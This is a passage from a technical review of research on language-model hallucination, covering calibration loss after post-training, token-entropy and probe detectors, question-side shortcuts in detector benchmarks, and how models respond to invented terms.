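Without the method, all four models had negative scores when a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better by never answering. This is fairly strong evidence that leading assistants of late 2025 answered too readily, even when the question stated the penalty for a mistake. However, the scores reflect the models' decisions to answer, not their token probabilities.

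### Objections to the argument

The theory's bound on hallucination applies only to models that stay close to their training text, as base models do. A program that answered from a database and said "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. Some critics use this example to object that the theory makes hallucination look inevitable, but Kalai and colleagues agree with them about the program. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, also says hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain.

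Invented references are harder to explain. Authors publicise their work, so few article titles occur only once in the training text. Kalai and Vempala therefore found no statistical reason for a model to invent titles, yet made-up references are among the best-known hallucinations. They suggested limited capacity as a cause, and the later articles similarly say that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. That is plausible, but it means that the number of facts seen only once cannot predict this kind of error.

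*Innovation* (2026) sets out the assumptions behind the 2023 bound, including a weaker version in which an unseen statement's chance of being true can differ from the average by up to a fixed factor. It also distinguishes the claim that a calibrated model must sometimes hallucinate from the claim about how often. The second claim is less secure for birthplaces than for birthdays, because few facts about people have as little pattern as birthdays, while a birthplace guessed from a name will sometimes be right. For someone with a Polish name, Warsaw is a much better guess than a small village in Portugal.

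Calibration in this sense may not be desirable. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) deliberately made models less calibrated by concentrating their probability on well-learned facts, and the models hallucinated less. This fits the theory, in which a model can make fewer errors if δ is larger.

The claim about grading has less direct support. Kang and colleagues' experiment with Llama 2 showed that a model learns to guess or abstain depending on the reward for each. This demonstrates the mechanism on a small scale, but does not show that benchmark scores are the main reason commercial assistants guess. As Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, users rarely state a penalty for mistakes, so a model that abstains sensibly when told the penalty may not do so in ordinary use.

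### How post-training changes confidence

The idea that base models are calibrated and assistants are not goes back several years. Kalai and colleagues cite two early sources for the calibration of base models, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* by Kadavath and colleagues (2022) and OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023). A figure in the GPT-4 report shows that the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well before reinforcement learning and less well afterwards.

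Recent papers mostly repeat this conclusion. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) states that training on instructions and human preferences harms calibration even when accuracy improves. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) assumes this harm and uses the base model to correct the assistant's confidence. These papers rely partly on the same earlier studies, so they are not independent confirmations.

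*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that post-trained models were more confident in an answer when the conversation presented it as their own than when the user supplied it. The chat format itself may therefore raise confidence, because it marks the reply as the assistant's.

The same paper cites evidence that an assistant's stated confidence can be better calibrated than its token probabilities, though other work found that stated confidence was also too high. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) notes that post-training changes stated confidence too. Stated confidence did poorly in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, so asking the model how sure it is may not help with invented terms.

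### Confident errors before and after post-training

The most detailed recent comparison is a preprint by Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), *The Alignment Paradox*. They put 22,267 factual questions to five base models and their post-trained versions, always taking the most probable token. For each answer of T tokens they calculated

p̄ = exp((1/T) · Σₜ ln pₜ)

which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, or 1 divided by the perplexity. They counted a wrong answer as a confident error if p̄ was at least 0.95.

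| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, post-trained | Increase | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 14.1 times | 0.097 | 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 35.4 times | 0.042 | 0.400 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 15.7 times | 0.018 | 0.262 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 10.0 times | 0.017 | 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 19.8 times | 0.066 | 0.371 |

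The increases are large partly because the post-trained models gave more confident answers overall, both right and wrong. LLaMA-3.1-8B's confident correct answers, for example, rose from 1,406 to 4,996. The share of confident answers that were wrong is a fairer measure, and it rose by a factor of 3 to 10, from 3–4% in the base models to 11–26% in the post-trained ones. This is still a serious failure, because if the models' probabilities were accurate, at most 5% of answers given a probability of 0.95 or more would be wrong.

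The score p̄ is the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, so it can be much higher than the probability of the whole answer. Eleven tokens with a geometric mean of 0.95 have a joint probability of 0.57. The score can also understate a model's confidence when the model answers in full sentences, because some of the words could easily have been different. One fine-tuned version of Mistral replied in sentences of about 11 tokens and made 13 confident errors, against 186 for its base model. Yet its first-token entropy had fallen from 3.15 to 1.98 nats.

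A better test of post-training follows one model through its stages with answers of nearly constant length. Huang and colleagues did this with Tülu 3, an open series built on LLaMA-3.1-8B:

| Stage | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that were wrong | First-token entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 | 4% | 3.63 |
| After training on example answers | 258 | 8% | 2.82 |
| After training on preferences | 621 | 12% | 2.15 |
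| After reinforcement learning with checkable answers | 852 | 13% | 1.94 |

Confidence grew at every stage, and first-token entropy nearly halved.

Confident errors also tended to recur, with 68% of Mistral's coming back when Huang and colleagues sampled ten new answers with some randomness. They report that semantic entropy's AUROC for separating right from wrong answers fell from 0.78 in base models to 0.51 after post-training. It is unclear whether these figures cover all questions or mainly the confident answers, which hardly vary between samples. Semantic entropy probably does not fail on all assistants, because it predicted correctness fairly well for the post-trained models in Brzezinka's second study.

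The preprint contains several inconsistencies. Confident errors in Qwen3-8B rise 35.4-fold in the main table but 10.0-fold in the test of prompt formats. Post-training lowers accuracy by 8 to 11 percentage points in the main table, but in a breakdown by dataset it raises accuracy in every model listed. Calibration error rises steeply in both, so it is fairly safe to conclude that post-training worsens calibration, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

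### The share due to the chat format

Huang and colleagues compared three conditions to separate the effect of the new parameters from that of the chat format. The base model received an instruction and two solved examples. The post-trained model received the question either in its usual chat format or with only the labels "Q:" and "A:".

| Model | Base model | Post-trained, chat format | Post-trained, bare prompt |
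|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

With the bare prompt, the post-trained models still made 4.1 to 13.7 times as many confident errors as the base models. (The preprint's introduction gives the range as 4.1 to 6.0, which leaves out Mistral.) Dropping the chat format removed 49% of the increase in Mistral, 66% in Qwen3 and 85% in LLaMA. Huang and colleagues conclude that the changed parameters account for most of the overconfidence, but these counts suggest that the chat format accounts for most of it in Qwen3 and LLaMA and about half in Mistral.

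The comparison is also confounded. Huang and colleagues describe the bare prompts as identical to those for the base models, but the bare templates in their appendix lack the base prompts' instruction and two examples. Giving the post-trained models exactly the same prompts as the base models would show how much of the effect remains.

### Where in the network the confidence appears

Huang and colleagues used the logit lens to track the logit margin between the top two tokens through Mistral-7B's 32 layers. It stayed near zero until about layer 26, then passed 4 in the last few layers. A margin of 4 makes the top token about 55 times as likely as the second.

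Correct confident answers and the base model's rare confident errors followed almost the same course. The late jump therefore seems to be how the network arrives at any confident prediction, true or false. It does not explain why post-training produces more false ones. An appendix reports much lower entropy at layer 16 in the post-trained model than in the base model, so the effect of post-training may begin well before the last layers.

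When the models made confident errors about obscure subjects, the first token of the correct answer had a median rank of 42 in Mistral and 16 in Qwen, compared with 6 and 5 for general trivia. The errors about obscure subjects were therefore usually not near misses on facts the model had learned.

The proposed cause is direct preference optimisation, a common form of post-training that uses pairs of replies, one preferred to the other. Its loss is −ln σ(βΔ), where Δ is how much training has raised the log probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, β is a positive constant, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A larger Δ always lowers this loss, so training keeps pushing Δ up, even when the model has no knowledge that favours either reply.

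However, the pressure fades as βΔ grows, and at βΔ = 4 it is less than 4% of what it was at zero. When Huang and colleagues limited the gap, confident errors after one pass through the data fell only from 1,630 to 1,591. After eight passes, the limit reduced them from 2,409 to 1,559. Unlimited gaps may therefore explain the rise in confident errors during prolonged training, but probably not most of the original increase. In Tülu 3, confident errors had already quadrupled before any training on preferences.

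### Reading probabilities after an invented term

All the questions in this comparison had real answers. Confident errors were most common for subjects with 10 to 10,000 monthly Wikipedia views, and nobody has established whether invented names would produce more or fewer of them. A post-trained model might treat Roman Lewandowicz like an obscure footballer and name a city with a probability of 0.95, or it might decline to answer with the same probability.

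If post-training pushes entropy towards zero for both real and invented terms, that would also explain why Liu and colleagues saw a less clear gap between the two in the chat versions of Llama 2. A tester should therefore measure the base model as well as the chat version when both are available.

If an assistant has no public base version, a tester can estimate how far to trust its probabilities by asking it the same question about obscure real people whose details are on record. If only half of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.9 are correct, then a probability of 0.9 after an invented name is no evidence of knowledge.

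## Using the signal to detect hallucinations

A hallucination detector scores an answer, or part of one, and the score should be higher when the content is false. Output confidence is an attractive basis for this score because the model already computes it. It should work for Roman Lewandowicz, since a model that has learned nothing about him should spread its probability over several cities. But models also make false statements about people they have learned a lot about, and we have no reason to expect a sign of unfamiliarity in those cases.

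### Errors about the unknown and errors about the known

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with two prompts. A model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston may complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland". For Barack Obama, who was born in Honolulu, the same model may write "Chicago", because his name often appears with that city in its training text.

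To sort errors into these two kinds, they gave LLaMA-3-8B 12,293 unfinished sentences made from Wikidata facts. For each wrong answer, they blocked the model's attention to the name and measured how far the next-token distribution moved. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the divergence D(p‖q):

JS(p, q) = ½ · D(p‖m) + ½ · D(q‖m), where m = (p + q) / 2

Here p and q are the distributions before and after the block. The result is zero if the name made no difference, and 1 bit if the two distributions have no tokens in common. Cheang and colleagues called an error "associated" if it depended on the name more than correct answers did on average, and "unassociated" otherwise. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

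Existing detectors separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, but for associated errors the range was 0.48 to 0.69, which at the lower end is no better than guessing. A familiarity signal depends on the name and not the claim, so it is equally strong whether the model goes on to write "Honolulu" or "Chicago". A model trained to decline likewise learned to refuse 82% of the questions behind unassociated errors but only 33% of those behind associated ones.

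Part of this result follows from the definition, because associated errors are defined as those that depend on the name as much as correct answers do. Cheang and colleagues therefore also disturbed the hidden states at the name and at the end of the prompt, which they had not used to sort the errors, and again found that associated errors behaved like correct answers.

The likely kind of error depends on how famous the subject is. Among the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia views, 94% of answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. Among those with the most views, the shares were 34% and 14%. A familiarity signal would remain useful for famous subjects, since unassociated errors were still more than twice as common as associated ones, but it would miss many of the errors.

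Answers about invented names should mostly be unassociated, except when the name itself suggests an answer. If a model places Lewandowicz in Warsaw because his surname looks Polish, blocking attention to the name would change the prediction, so the answer could count as associated even though the model has learned nothing about him.

Other researchers sort errors by whether the model could have given the right answer. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, found that models often answer wrongly despite having the necessary knowledge. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, propose a test of this that needs no access to the model's internals. The tester repeats a question in different words, with different instructions and with different sampling settings:

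- If any version produces the right answer, the error is a "semantic illusion".
- If none does, and the model never expresses uncertainty, the error is a "confabulation".
- If none does, but the model expresses uncertainty at least once, the case doesn't count as a hallucination.

Kim and colleagues used thirty paraphrases, but about ten were enough to reproduce most of their labels. A right answer to just one paraphrase is weak evidence of knowledge, because a model that guesses a different Polish city each time will sometimes name the right one. For the typical semantic illusion, the two models tested answered only 13% and 17% of the paraphrases correctly.

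When Kim and colleagues applied this scheme to 14 recent methods, the detectors flagged open expressions of uncertainty more often than either kind of hallucination. A detector can therefore score well on a benchmark by flagging answers that already express uncertainty. For confabulations, internal signals were more informative than output signals. An answer about an invented person's birthplace is a confabulation unless the model admits uncertainty, because no rewording of the question can elicit a correct answer.

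For questions about real subjects, failure to recall stored facts may now be a larger problem than missing knowledge. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), leading models had encoded nearly all the facts tested but often failed to retrieve them. Reasoning before answering recovered a substantial share of those facts. A method that detects only missing knowledge would overlook many of these models' errors. Reasoning can't recover facts about an invented term, but it could help a model conclude that the term is unknown.

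### Which token to read

Once a model has begun a made-up name, the rest of it is often easy to predict. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, measured this effect in answers, summaries and other texts that four open chat models wrote from source material. Annotators marked the passages that the source contradicted or didn't support. Entropy distinguished the first token of such a passage from ordinary tokens with an AUROC close to 0.8, but the AUROC for the tokens after it was only slightly above 0.5.

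Averaging entropy over an answer can hide uncertainty at the start. Suppose a model invents a football club for Lewandowicz, and the club's name takes eight tokens. The first has an entropy of 2 bits because many clubs are possible, and the other seven have 0.1 bits each because they only complete the name. The mean is (2 + 7 · 0.1) / 8, or 0.34 bits. A true answer with 0.35 bits at every token has a higher mean, so a detector based on the mean would rate the true answer as more doubtful. A detector based on the maximum would rank them correctly, with 2 bits for the invented answer and 0.35 bits for the true one.

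Snel and Oh's result is less useful for a single answer than the AUROC of 0.8 suggests, because the first token's AUROC varied widely between responses. They tested versions of Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, and the errors were departures from a supplied text rather than gaps in what the models had learned. The effect probably also applies to invented terms, because it comes from the way text continues.

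A detector also has to find the first doubtful token without knowing where the error is. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) examined 500 full-sentence answers from Qwen3.5-9B and located the token where each one began to give the requested fact. Average entropy peaked at this "commitment step" in both right and wrong answers. But the highest-entropy token in an answer was the commitment step in only 20% of cases, and within one token of it in 32%. A detector that picks the highest-entropy token will therefore often flag a choice of wording instead of the requested fact.

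The first token of an answer may also be right when the answer is wrong. In an example from Yeom and colleagues, the correct answer is Adam Smith but the model writes "Adam Levine". A detector that checks only "Adam" would miss the error, which begins at the second token. In their models with at least 70 billion parameters, the entropy of the second token was about 0.05 when the first two tokens began a correct answer, and substantially higher when the second token was wrong.

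In a date, the error may come even later. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "born in 2002", where only the last digits may be wrong. Its method scores every token in a name, date or citation and uses the highest score for the whole item.

### Comparing detectors

Obeso and colleagues compared uncertainty scores with probes on long answers full of names and dates, and on short answers to trivia questions. The scores included semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues had applied to hallucination detection in *Nature* in 2024. The probes were a linear probe and a LoRA probe, which also trained small additions to the model's layers that can slightly change what the model writes. The table gives the AUROC for separating false items from true ones.

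| Detector | Llama 8B, long answers | Llama 70B, long answers | Llama 8B, trivia | Llama 70B, trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Token entropy | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| LoRA probe | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Token entropy does well on short trivia answers, and for the 8B model it beats the linear probe. All three uncertainty scores are much weaker on long answers, possibly because high entropy there often reflects the many ways to continue a paragraph. Semantic entropy takes more compute than token entropy but does no better in any column.

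The probes had the advantage of training on about 25,000 labelled answers. Claude 4 Sonnet labelled the long answers by searching the web for each item, and a human annotator agreed with 84% of its labels in a sample of 50. The same procedure labelled the long test answers, so a probe, unlike entropy, could improve its score by learning the procedure's mistakes. This may explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

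Even the best probe would be hard to rely on. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of true items, the LoRA probe for the 70B model caught 72% of the false ones in long answers, while token entropy caught 30%. In a text with 80 true items and 20 false ones, the probe would flag about 14 of the false items and 8 of the true ones.

Obeso and colleagues also had the 70B model stop and decline whenever a token's probe score crossed a threshold. Without this rule, the model attempted about 80% of a set of difficult factual questions and got fewer than 30% of its attempts right. Lower thresholds made the remaining answers more accurate, but a meaningful reduction in hallucinations also eliminated about half of the correct answers.

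A newer approach uses more of the information in the entropies. Villani and colleagues, who criticised averages for discarding information, combine the mean entropy of an answer with its maximum:

score = √(F₀(mean entropy) · F₀(maximum entropy))

F₀(x) is the share of tokens with entropy of at most x in a reference set of correct answers. In the example of the invented club, suppose F₀ is 0.70 at both 0.34 and 0.35 bits and 0.99 at 2 bits. The invented answer then scores √(0.70 · 0.99), or 0.83, and the true one scores 0.70. The maximum corrects the order, which the mean had reversed.

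Villani and colleagues tested the score on ten models and eight sets of questions. The shape of the entropy distribution differed between true and false answers in all 80 combinations, even after they removed any difference in the mean. But for Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, the two models they present as representative, the score's AUROC was only about 0.005 higher than perplexity's on average, well within the uncertainty of the individual figures. The score did better than perplexity on some sets of questions and worse on others. They also used the same 500 answers to build the reference and to measure performance. They acknowledge that the score is weak on answers of fewer than ten tokens, which includes most birthplaces, and that no such method can detect an error when the entropies look the same as for a true answer.

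Yeom and colleagues instead measured how much probability the model had given to the right answer when it produced a wrong one. They added up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin an accepted spelling of the right answer. In one example about Saint Basil's Cathedral, the model gave "Saint" 0.24, "C" 0.13 and "St" 0.12, about 0.5 in total. But the most likely single token was "Mos", the start of a wrong answer, at 0.31, so a system that always picks the top token would answer incorrectly. Entropy can't show that about half the probability was on different spellings of one answer.

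A wrong answer counted as a "commitment failure" if the tokens that could begin the right answer had a total probability of at least 0.2. The share of errors that were commitment failures rose with model size, from 16% in the smallest post-trained models to 47% in Llama-3.1-70B. Large models therefore often seem to have the right answer available when they make a mistake.

However, in about 80% of these failures the model's first token was a possible beginning of the right answer, and only the continuation was wrong. For example, "Adam" in "Adam Levine" counts as a possible beginning of "Adam Smith", although the model may never have given the economist a high probability. The stricter cases, where the top token didn't fit the right answer at all, made up 10% of Llama-3.1-70B's errors. The scoring also marked an answer as wrong if it contained none of the listed spellings, so some failures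 may have been correct answers in an unlisted form.

In these stricter cases, the probability of the wrong top token rose with size in the post-trained models, from 0.31 to 0.57 in the Qwen family, but stayed near 0.30 in base models of the same sizes. That matches the loss of signal after post-training in other experiments, and it may help explain why token entropy did worse on trivia with the 70B model than with the 8B one. The measure can't serve as a detector because it adds up the probabilities of the right answer's spellings, which requires knowing the right answer, and an invented term has none.

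### Detectors that learn from the question

A detector can also predict errors without using anything about the model's knowledge. If a model is good at science questions and bad at history questions, a detector can do well by recognising history questions. It can also recognise yes-or-no questions, where even a random guess is right half the time. It can even exploit mistakes in the answer key. One dataset accepts only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, so a model that gives another of his fields counts as wrong, and a detector can learn that such questions tend to produce "errors".

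Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, tested how well these clues in the questions predict hallucinations. They ran the questions through a separate language encoder with only 22.7 million parameters and trained a classifier on its output to predict whether LLaMA-3-8B would answer correctly. The classifier had no access to LLaMA's activations or probabilities, but its AUROC was still between 0.67 and 0.83 on five sets of short factual questions.

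The 0.83 came from a dataset called ParaRel. Seo and colleagues then divided it so that the test questions came from subject areas that were absent from the training questions:

| Predictor of LLaMA-3-8B's errors on ParaRel | Same subject areas | New subject areas |
|---|---|---|
| Question text only | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Neural probe on hidden states | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Output confidence, usual prompt | 0.71 | 0.60 |
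| Output confidence, one-word answer | 0.69 | 0.73 |

In the first column, the probe is only 0.06 better than a classifier that uses no information about the model. In the second, it loses much of its advantage over output confidence, and the confidence from a one-word answer is slightly better. Asking for one word probably helps because it puts the uncertainty about the answer into the first token. The same instruction might improve first-token entropy in tests with invented names.

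Seo and colleagues subtract the question-only AUROC from the probe's AUROC to estimate the part that reflects the model's own knowledge. This is only a rough guide, since AUROCs aren't additive. The subtraction may also remove some genuine signal. For example, a classifier can learn the shortcut that questions about famous people are easier, but they are easier because the model has learned more about those people.

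The probes from Obeso and colleagues may also rely on clues of this kind. A probe trained on one model's text also detected false items in text by other models, usually with an AUROC within 0.02 to 0.04 of its result on its own model's text. The probe can evidently work without the internal state of the model that wrote the text. It could be using what its own model has learned about the items, or have learned that certain details, such as legal citations, are often false.

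Tests with invented terms need a similar baseline that sees only the term, like the letters-only classifier in Brzezinka's second study.

### Declining to answer about invented terms

A familiarity signal inside a model protects users only if the model, or software around it, acts on the signal. Steering experiments have shown that such a signal can control refusals, but the Bielik models almost never declined to describe an invented athlete. The largest test of whether models decline to describe invented technical terms is *PhantomBench*, which contains 62,411 invented terms and entities from medicine, science, law, sport, politics and other areas.

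Its terms come from replacing half the words in a real term with other words or blends of words. For example, "enteric" and "macromolecule" give "entermolecule", which turns "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". Its entities combine a common pattern with a more specific phrase, as in "Battle for Wagner". The researchers then searched for each result in Dolma, a collection of 2.3 trillion tokens of text, and discarded anything that occurred there in any of four capitalisations. Two people also rated samples for plausibility. The invented terms seemed as plausible and as specific as rare real ones, while the invented entities seemed equally plausible but less specific.

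The search can't prove that a term doesn't exist, because Dolma stops in 2023 and doesn't contain everything. A harder problem is that a phrase can make sense without ever having appeared in print. One of the invented terms is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug, so it is reasonable for a model to explain the phrase as skin inflammation caused by levamisole, but the benchmark would count this as a hallucination.

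The benchmark scores replies and does not record token probabilities. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, judged whether each reply abstained, and the hallucination rate is the share of replies that did not abstain. Over the whole benchmark, the rates of six open models ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. The average rate was 16.2% for questions about whether the thing exists and 33.4% for questions about what it means. The table gives rates, in per cent, for a subset of terms.

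| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14 | 26 | 1 | 4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 11 | 51 | 6 | 22 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 3 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 4 | 14 | 7 | 14 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33 | 87 | 69 | 85 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 4 | 55 | 55 | 73 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 2 | 41 | 31 | 44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 35 | 2 | 16 |

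Larger models don't reliably invent meanings less often. In the Qwen 3 family, rates generally fell up to 14 billion parameters and then rose at 32 billion, and Llama's 70B model invented meanings about twice as often as the 8B one. Medical and legal training had mixed effects. The average rate fell from 90% to 47% in a medical version of Gemma 3 4B but rose from 64% to 90% in a legal version of Mistral 7B.

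GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, nearly always denied that an invented term exists when asked directly, but often supplied a meaning or a place when the question assumed the term existed. It did this less often with more reasoning, but the comparison counts only replies that reached a final answer. With more reasoning, the model more often reached its length limit before answering, so the two rates being compared may be based on somewhat different sets of terms. The higher rates of reasoning models could also come from other differences in their training, because the benchmark doesn't compare them with otherwise identical models.

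A low hallucination rate may mean that a model declines too often. Of the six open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B abstained most on invented terms, but they also tended to abstain more on common real ones. Abstentions can also contain errors. Of 64 that the researchers checked by hand, 11 contained false information about something related.

*PhantomBench* also compares invented terms with real ones that occur at most 15 times in Dolma. Across 64 combinations of model, question and dataset, abstention rates for invented terms had a correlation of 0.76 with those for rare terms, but only 0.32 with those for common terms, which occur at least 500 times. Invented terms are therefore a reasonable substitute for rare ones when comparing models. The rates aren't necessarily equal, though, and the correlation may partly reflect that models can't reliably distinguish a rare term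 from a nonexistent one.

The newest closed models in the benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, are well behind the leading models of late 2026, so these rates should not be applied to current assistants. The researchers also noticed that assistants with web search often decline to answer questions about invented terms, probably because the search finds nothing, but they give no rates.

Adding probabilities would make the benchmark much more useful for detecting hallucinations. A tester could run one of the open models on invented, rare and common terms and record the entropy at the first token of each answer. If Gemma's entropy rose on invented terms even when it made up a meaning, the signal would be present but its answers would not reflect it. If the entropy stayed low, a detector based on confidence would fail too.

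### Whether the model registers that it is guessing

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* argues that the signal is present and that made-up answers are guesses. A student who doesn't know who negotiated a treaty could write "John Smith" and would very occasionally be right, but most students are too embarrassed to do this. Training gives a model no such reason to hold back, because it rewards right guesses and doesn't punish wrong ones more than any other failure to predict the text. The post therefore treats declining to answer, rather than guessing, as the behavior that needs explaining, and attributes it to post-training.

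The post also claims that the model registers the answer as a guess. As evidence, it says that researchers have seen features related to deception become active while a model hallucinates. Alexander considered calling such answers lies but decided against it, because the model has no better answer to conceal.

A reader of Astral Codex Ten objected that an internal difference between recalled and made-up answers is not the same as knowing which is which. Studies of human memory have found different brain activity for true and false recollections even when people were equally willing to call both true. Similarly, a probe may find a difference that has no effect on what the model says about its own certainty.

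Some of the evidence fits the idea that a model registers when it is guessing. GPT-OSS-20B explained terms that it also said did not exist, so it seems to have had information that could have stopped the explanation. But a model might also deny unfamiliar terms by default, since asking whether a term exists suggests doubt. Asking the same question about rare real terms would show how much the denials depend on the particular term.

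The idea fits other errors badly. In Huang and colleagues' work, post-trained models gave many wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95, so the models' own probabilities don't suggest they were guessing. In the experiments by Cheang and colleagues, errors such as giving "Chicago" as Obama's birthplace looked much the same internally as correct answers. The idea is therefore more plausible for invented terms than for false statements about famous people, and even for invented terms it needs evidence from probabilities or activations as well as from the model's replies.
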